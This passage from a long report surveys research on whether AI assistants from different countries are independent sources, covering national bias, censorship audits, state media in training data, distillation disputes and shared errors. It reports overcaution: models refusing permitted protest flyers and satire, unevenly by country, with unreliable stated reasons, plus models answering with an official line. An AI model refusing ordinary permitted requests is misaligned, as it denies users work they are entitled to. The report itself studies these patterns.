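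A simpler test found a less consistent home-country bias. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi, and among the places it rated, Taiwan and Japan scored highest. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Both American models rated Donald Trump, who was then president, below neutral. Grok rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, very highly, although its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly criticised him.

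It is unclear how well direct ratings like these predict what a model writes when nobody asks for a rating. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested eight recent models indirectly, by asking them to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming a language. The models had to guess who the enemy was from the language of the request and, in some versions, the dish's country of origin. All eight translated the recipe into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian and into Arabic when it was in Hebrew.

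The four Chinese models made very similar choices throughout. GPT-5, from OpenAI, made choices of language closer to theirs than to those of the other American models, while the French model, Mistral Large, differed greatly from all the other models. The study is exploratory, and a model might choose Russian simply because its training text often links Russia with the word "aggressor". Still, the study suggests that a second Chinese model may add little to the first, and that a model from another country is not always very different.

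### Where the national lean arises

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tried to find the stage of training at which a model starts to favour a country. For each of seven open-weight models, they compared the base model, which has had only pre-training, with the chat model that the developer made from it by post-training. Three of the models were Western (Mistral from France, and Llama and Gemma from the United States) and four were Chinese (Qwen, Baichuan, Yi and GLM).

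Each question described an invented dispute between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has strayed into its airspace. The model had to pick the country that acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

A model might pick a country just because its name came first, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and swapped which country was the aggressor. They then asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, since a model that really favours China should now choose the other country. Of 79 scenarios, they kept the 31 in which the answers usually reversed this way.

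They scored the answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model would choose China. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Negative numbers mean that the model favoured the other country. The Chinese models scored as follows in English:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
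| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China, but only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their developer's side. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight if each direction were a coin toss. A test that also counted the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence.

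The clearest European case was the chat version of France's Mistral model, which scored −1.46 on favouring France when prompted in English and +0.45 when prompted in French. The English score is not very reliable, because the model put little probability on either of the two permitted answers.

Instructing Qwen to be as neutral as possible reduced its score from about +3.1 to +1.4 but did not remove its preference. The preference also extended to invented countries. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and disfavoured the English-sounding Bretherland, while Mistral did the opposite. However, Qwen scored only +0.84 when it had to write out its reasons before choosing, so the forced choice may exaggerate how one-sided it would be in conversation.

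Bladon and Bent conclude that national bias originates in post-training, but the evidence supports a more cautious version of this claim. Base models are not trained to answer questions, so a multiple-choice test may miss preferences they have. The GLM base model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already had some post-training. All seven models are small, and the scenarios deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects on which Chinese developers have the strongest reasons to intervene.

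The conclusion also seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that models mostly held their stances on policy issues before post-training. Both could be right if models absorb general attitudes to subjects such as welfare or the environment from their training text and learn to take a country's side later.

If so, a user who wants independent views can expect some real disagreement about international disputes, even between models that learned from much the same text, because different companies trained them to answer. But the disagreement would be fairly shallow, because post-training can change which side a model takes without giving it much new information about the world.

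The disagreement between models could also disappear quickly, because developers can redo post-training without building a new model from scratch. The developer's country is also a poor guide to a model's answers. Yi, for example, is a Chinese model, but it is not a good source for Beijing's side of an argument.

### Chinese models under Japanese names

Users sometimes cannot tell which country a model came from. Ito and Takaguchi identified 19 open-weight models that six companies in Japan had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. The companies typically trained the Chinese model further on Japanese text and released it under a new name. Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency ran projects in which some of these models were registered as "domestic base models".

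Ito and Takaguchi asked 25 models 300 questions to find out whether Chinese restrictions had survived. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers meet the government's requirements. They concerned overthrowing the state, damaging its image and splitting the country. The researchers searched the replies for phrases that signal a refusal or a reservation, such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

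On average, such phrases appeared in 40.7% of the Chinese models' replies and 5.8% of those from four versions of Meta's Llama. Of the four Japanese models tested, two never used the phrases, one used them in 11% of its replies and the fourth in 35.7%. Asked about Taiwan, one of these models replied that the island is "an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution.

All four models had received further training on Japanese text, so it is unclear why two of them lost the restrictions and two kept them. The figures are also harder to interpret because a cautious model from any country might refuse some of the questions, such as one asking how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. One of the Llama models refused or hedged on 21% of the set. More importantly, the researchers asked every question in Chinese. Japanese customers would normally write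 in Japanese, and the restrictions might be weaker or stronger in that language.

A person in Tokyo could compare a Chinese assistant with a "Japanese" one and take their agreement as confirmation, even though both descend from Qwen. But a shared origin doesn't always mean shared restrictions, since two of the four Japanese models no longer showed them at all. A user would need to know both the original model and what later training changed, and companies seldom disclose the details of that training.

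### What audits cannot show

Auditors choose questions likely to expose differences, so the refusal rates they report are far higher than most people would encounter. DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate comes from a list full of questions about dissidents and protests. Someone who asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets may never see a political refusal, although censorship can also affect requests that don't seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

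Ordinary users also phrase questions differently from auditors. An auditor sends a neat question in a new conversation, while a user may reveal an opinion, misspell a name, or reach the sensitive subject after ten messages about something else. Pan and Xu point out that calling Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist might change the reply. Lim and Röttger's writing requests are closer to normal use, but each one still has no earlier conversation before it. Pan and Xu also note that people who already know about a censored event may ask about it just to test the assistant. A less informed person who is refused doesn't get information they wanted.

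Most audits also send questions through an interface for software developers instead of testing the finished product. When Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot's public website by hand, it sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history, which their main figures do not capture. Audits that count refusals can also miss a model that has learned to answer with the official line instead of refusing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an audit of models that handle both images and text, describes this change in its title. If the change is widespread, refusal rates could fall while censorship continues in a form that is harder to notice.

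The results also depend on who judges whether an answer is neutral. Lim and Röttger used an American model as their judge and checked its judgments against those of university students from Singapore and mainland China. Another judge might have classified some answers differently as neutral or critical. They took their issues from American and Chinese news, which excluded any subject that journalists in both countries ignored. Comparing models also cannot reveal a value that all of them share.

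## Evidence of shared training material and shared values

To find values that all the models share, researchers need to compare the models with something outside them, such as the answers people in each country give to the same questions.

### Chinese models, American answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten American and ten Chinese models. The American models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, and the Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5. The first questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. The second had 19 questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism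 can ever be justified, taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey.

The researchers already had human answers to both, from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents for the moral questionnaire and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans for the survey questions. They gave each model every question 20 times and averaged its ratings. After adjusting for the tendency of some people and models to rate everything high or low, they scored how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical priorities and 0 means no relation.

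All 20 models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On the survey questions, the models' average similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, with no sign that a model's origin made a difference. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model it was from China, only slightly reduced the lean toward American answers.

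Much of the gap came from a few topics. The models and the American respondents rated statements about care much higher than the Chinese respondents did. They also found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits harder to justify. The Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

The survey result is more reliable than the moral questionnaire result. On the questionnaire, even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so the questionnaire separates the two populations poorly. All 20 models still leaned towards the Americans far more than the average Chinese answer did. However, the main comparison on the survey left out five models, including GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5, which refused at least one question every time.

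Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because developers keep their training data secret. About half the text on the web is in English, which may push every developer's model in the same direction. Post-training may also contribute, because developers in both countries commonly train their models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is close to "care" in the questionnaire. If so, a developer in Beijing who adopts this standard training method also gives its model the moral priority that comes with it.

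### Why other studies find a difference

Haslett and colleagues also describe a 2024 comparison that reached a different result. The two American models it tested, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, expressed individualist values, while the two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones. The human comparison group was only 30 Chinese university students, whom the researchers treated as a stand-in for Westerners.

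Both results could still be right, because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose that on a hypothetical scale of collectivism, the average American scores 0 and the average Chinese person scores 10. If an American model scores 1 and a Chinese model scores 3, the Chinese model is more collectivist, but both are much closer to the average American. Comparing the models only with each other would show a national difference, while comparing them with people would show that both lean American.

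The results also depend on the topics covered, and the same model can look American on divorce and Chinese on Taiwan. The World Values Survey has 290 questions, but some of those on security and political regimes have no answers from Chinese respondents, so Haslett and colleagues used only the section on ethics. Their 19 questions are mostly about personal conduct. Political audits cover Taiwan, dissidents and the Communist Party, where Chinese developers have legal reasons to intervene.

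The format of a question can also affect the results. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier test that made Chinese and Western models choose between two goods in a dilemma. The models put the community ahead of the individual in about 72% of cases, and truth ahead of loyalty in about 93%. The first figure alone could make all of the models seem collectivist. Liu, Gu and colleagues also compared more than 20 models themselves. They found that neither the Chinese nor the Western group represented different cultures reliably, and that both underrepresented the views of younger people, so switching from a Chinese model to a Western one would not correct that problem.

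### Chinese state media in American models

Influence also runs from China to the United States. The experiment in which Waight and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on government-scripted news was one of six linked studies. The other five look for signs of the same influence in commercial models.

The collection of state media held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. A web document counted as a match if it shared long sequences of words with one of these articles. The overall match rate in the open training dataset was 1.64%, but it ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

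OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised. They picked 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave a model the first ten words and checked whether it supplied the rest. Five models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. This is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test can't identify the source of a phrase in the training data, which could have been a blog or a foreign newspaper that quoted the original.

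In the retraining experiment, the original Llama 2 answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After extra pre-training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country. The same amount of randomly chosen Chinese web text did not change the answer. The researchers then put every version through standard post-training in English, and the slant remained. It also spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and less so to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

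If state media has shaped commercial models in the same way, they should be more favourable to China's government when they answer in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, then translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which question had been asked in Chinese. They chose the answer to the Chinese question in 75.3% of pairs, but only about half the time on questions unrelated to China. When language models judged the answers, the figure for questions about China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had typed into chatbots and Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results.

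The pattern extends beyond China. The study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press is less free, models describe the country's leaders and institutions more favourably in its own language than in English.

Newer models behave similarly. The *Model Audit* on the project's website covers nine later models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered 828 political questions about six countries in both languages, and a panel of language models judged each pair of answers. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Unlike the original study, the audit drops any question that a model refused in either language, which removes nearly a quarter of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Cross-National Audit* on the same site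 finds that the link with press freedom also holds for newer models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer more favourable in only 59% of the pairs about China. Its English answers were already strongly favourable, so the small gap does not indicate neutrality. The site's *Cross-Model Audit* compares models within each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of the average model. An American model and a Chinese model can therefore lean in the same direction in Chinese, but to very different degrees.

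Waight and colleagues make a strong case for the direction of state media's effect on commercial models, but they don't measure its size. People writing in Chinese may describe their country more warmly without any prompting from the government, which would also produce a gap between languages. The memorisation test shows that the models were probably trained on state media text, and the retraining shows that such text can shift a model. But only a developer could measure the effect on a commercial model, by training it without the text and comparing the results. The researchers say that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best fits all six.

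Other governments publish on a similar scale. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* collects 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, and notes that assistants now retrieve text from the web when they answer, as well as learning from it. It found that Russia's English-language state media covers international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's focuses on Ukraine. An assistant that searches in English for news about a third country may therefore find Russia's account more often than Ukraine's, wherever its developer is based.

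### Refusals that match other countries' laws

A government's restrictions on speech may also affect models it does not regulate. The Oversight Board, a group of experts that rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, tested ten models from five American developers and DeepSeek in March 2026. Meta, which owns both platforms and made one of the models, funds the Board through an independent trust.

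The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the testers asked models to write protest flyers criticising four targets, and satirical limericks about them. The targets were a named person, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. The requests were in English, came from Australia and went to the models directly, without the filters of a finished product. Neutral or flattering replies counted as refusals.

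On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 27 times, and the sample had only ten places. The averages also conceal large differences between models:

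| Model | Developer's country | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
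| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how often it refuses requests about the restrictive places. The American models Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro refused them exactly as often as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. If an American model refused to write an Australian a flyer for a protest against the Saudi government, the Australian would have done better to try another American model than a Chinese one.

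Some refusals were uneven. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes on the grounds that it could not criticise any political leader, but produced all five against Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick refused a flyer about Xi on the grounds that such material could be illegal in China, although the request came from Australia. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their refusals are unreliable.

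The Board could not establish why the models behaved this way. They may have learned to associate certain governments with danger from their training text, or developers may have made them cautious for legal or commercial reasons. Concern for the user's safety probably explains some of it. When asked separately whether to join a protest, the models mentioned risk in 57% of their rationales for advising against it in restrictive places, compared with 12% in permissive places. Taiwan's result is also hard to explain by local law, since Taiwan has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, points out that neither this report nor the work on state media shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

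The models split along national lines again when the Board asked them directly whether leaders and institutions were doing a good job, and whether people should support them or protest against them. DeepSeek-V3 took the side of the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about China, while Grok 4 Fast did so in 2% of its 60. A user who asked both models would notice that disagreement at once. The user would be less likely to notice a shared reluctance to write a protest flyer, because a second refusal seems to confirm that the request was improper.

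### Copying between developers

Models can also come to resemble each other through distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to another model and trains its own model to give similar replies. The developer does not need the other model's parameters. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

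In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the technical infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from industry partners, and traced some accounts to particular researchers. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

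The American government joined in on September 8, 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning about distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the agencies listed variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets and dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

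China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Some researchers outside the Chinese government were also sceptical when American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

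Anthropic's account is detailed, but outsiders can't check the company's logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these developers and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much of a finished model came from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

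The traits a copy inherits should depend largely on what the copier asked the original model. Anthropic says the three developers mainly wanted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. A model that learns from millions of replies about code will probably pick up the original's programming habits, including some of its mistakes. It seems less likely to pick up a view on divorce, although Haslett and colleagues suggest that a copy might absorb the original's values along with its skills. Copying probably doesn't fully explain their own results, which they published in December 2025, before the alleged Alibaba campaign began. Training on large amounts of English text could also produce an American lean without any copying.

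Distillation does not have to preserve political restrictions, because the copier chooses which replies to keep and can add its own post-training. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), a White House official warned in April 2026 that distillation can strip out the safeguards that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Anthropic also claims that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. If that is right, an American model supplied some of the material for Chinese political training.

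A copied model could therefore reason like Claude, make some of Claude's errors and still take Beijing's side on Taiwan. Bladon and Bent's comparison of base and chat models supports this, since post-training moved most of the models towards their developer's side. Taiwan is the obvious subject for testing whether two assistants are independent, but it is also the subject on which a developer is most likely to have deliberately changed the answer. A sharp disagreement about Taiwan does not show that the two models reached their other answers separately.

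### What agreement between countries is worth

Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that the web text about it is right 80% of the time. If an American assistant calls the claim true because the text does, the user should be 80% confident. If a Chinese assistant repeats the same text, the user should still be only 80% confident. If the Chinese assistant had instead reached its answer from separate evidence of the same quality, the user could be about 94% confident. If it is equally likely to have repeated the text or used separate evidence, the user should be about 86% confident.

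Users rarely know which of these situations they are in. The companies do not publish their training data, and answers from developers in different countries seem independent even when the same text is behind both. The language of the question can offer a clue. If someone asks an American and a Chinese assistant in Chinese about the Communist Party, both answers draw on text that the Party helped to write. Asking again in English brings in different text, although with DeepSeek V4 Pro it would make little difference.

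Agreement between models is stronger evidence when one of the developers had a reason to avoid it. If a Chinese model confirms a fact that embarrasses the Chinese government, its training text contained that fact and its post-training did not suppress it. The same applies to an American model and facts that embarrass the US government. When neither government objects to the usual account, agreement shows only that the account is common in the training text. The account may well be true, as most web text about chemistry or geography is, but the second model's agreement adds little evidence.

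Values are harder to check because there is often no independent record to consult. A user who asks DeepSeek and ChatGPT whether parents may hit their children is likely to get similar answers, and could easily conclude that people in China and the United States agree. But the survey answers of thousands of Chinese people on this question differ, on average, from those of both Americans and the models. Asking a third or fourth assistant would probably not reveal this difference, so the user would have to ask people or look up survey results.

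## Statistical tests of whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers give many language models questions with known answers, then check whether the models fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong options. A teacher who suspects copying also looks at the wrong answers, because two students who studied separately will still share many right ones.

### Wrong answers to exam questions

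Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Their finding that two models choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time comes from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. The figure was lower on the company Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options instead of four, but it was further above chance:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
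|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that made two models more likely to agree on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. On HELM, being from the same company added only 2.2 points. Models of similar size also shared more errors.

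On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models, even if they came from different companies. This is a problem for triangulation, because people who compare assistants will mostly compare the leading ones. Part of the effect may be harmless, though. Strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on trick questions and questions where the answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong, two good models can both give the true answer and be marked wrong.

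Different company names are also weak evidence that two models are independent. Text Unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Asking a second AI assistant to check the first one's answer is less reliable when both make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, less accurate models scored too high because the grader marked any wrong answer that matched its own as correct.

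The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' ratings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none. But some applicants are unsuitable and good judges should all reject them, so it is hard to say how much of this agreement is excessive.

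### How much agreement to expect

Kim and colleagues' chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong options. This sets a low baseline for agreement, since exam writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and showed that the conclusion depends heavily on this kind of assumption. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.

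Suppose two unconnected models each answer 75% of questions correctly. If every question were equally hard, the models would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of them. Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. Each model still averages 75%, but the two are both right or both wrong on 70.5% of questions, even though they are still unconnected. A researcher who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra 8 points for a sign that the models were connected.

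Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to every answer option separately, so it could also account for tempting wrong options. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This does not rule out shared failures. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so the method infers difficulty from the number of models that fail. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the models appeared unrelated because the method had classed the questions they all failed as hard. Their similarity appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies. By the same logic, if every developer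 trained on text containing the same error, the method would class the affected questions as hard and miss the shared failure. Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, there is some baseline under which the models look independent.

They find the HELM data inconclusive on whether the models are too alike. The Hugging Face data are clearer, because those models fall into two groups that match their makers and model families better than any division by subject, such as mathematics or reading. This suggests that shared origins produce shared errors.

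Two assistants that make the same mistake will mislead a user whatever the cause, but the cause affects what the user should do next. If the question is hard for everybody, a third adviser probably won't help. If the models learned the mistake from the same text, a local expert or a model trained on different text might answer correctly.

The choice of baseline also affects estimates of how many independent sources a group of models is worth. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on which software packages involve cryptography, and estimated that the five votes were worth about 1.6 independent ones. The calculation treats all agreement as dependence, including agreement on correct answers, so five models that never made a mistake would count as a single source.

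### Forecasts of events

Forecasting avoids the problem of faulty answer keys, because events eventually show which answer was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three American models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined a model's error as its stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

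Spiro describes GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. With the average of 0.77, the formula for the effective number of sources gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), so the three models are worth about 1.2 independent sources.

Some of the models may have learned the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked, because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78. This filter would miss an outcome that only one or two of the models had learned.

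A more serious problem is that every model's error depends on the same outcome, so errors can be correlated even when forecasts are not. Suppose half of all questions resolve as yes, and two models pick their forecasts independently at random, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. That is higher than any correlation Spiro found, and it arises only because neither model can predict the outcome.

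The figure of 1.2 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how little a user gains by averaging the three forecasts, but it does not show that the models reason the same way. Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a comparison that would be fair only if the human errors came from similar questions and the same calculation. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared bias, which averaging their forecasts would not remove.

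*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from four American models, two Chinese models and one French model for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The forecasts were collected before each match, so the results could not have leaked to the models. The models' probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win had an average correlation of 0.943. The effective-number formula does not apply to this figure because it is a correlation between forecasts rather than errors.

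Averaging all seven models' forecasts improved on the typical single model by only 0.0047 on the Brier score, a measure of squared error. The models' individual scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. Letting the models search the web improved their forecasts by 0.023, about five times as much. Such close agreement between models need not be a fault, because competent forecasters with the same information should arrive at similar odds. Gemini's forecasts two hours before kick-off, made with web access, scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498.

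### Open-ended questions

Many requests, such as those for a slogan or a metaphor, have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 such requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. To compare answers, they used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score for two lists is close to 0 if the texts are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

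Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some models used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the paper's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver.

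Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this evidence does not establish its conclusion. They mainly object to using answers to different requests as the comparison. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to one request will look similar next to them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The share that passed 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence, was 20% when a language model judged which ideas were different and 32% when a clustering algorithm did.

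Some convergence remains after this correction. In the original data, about 61% of pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the description of two clusters. When they reread the time metaphors from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving, while the rest used many rarer images. This correction hardly makes the models look more varied, since the river comparison is even more dominant than the original description suggests. But time was a favourable example for the original argument, because it was among the least varied of 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models.

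Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but decided not to use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that developers need to change how they train models. Jiang and colleagues had based it partly on the finding that a setting meant to make answers more varied did not help much. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.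 However, more answers became impossible to classify, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Pairs from the same country and from different countries

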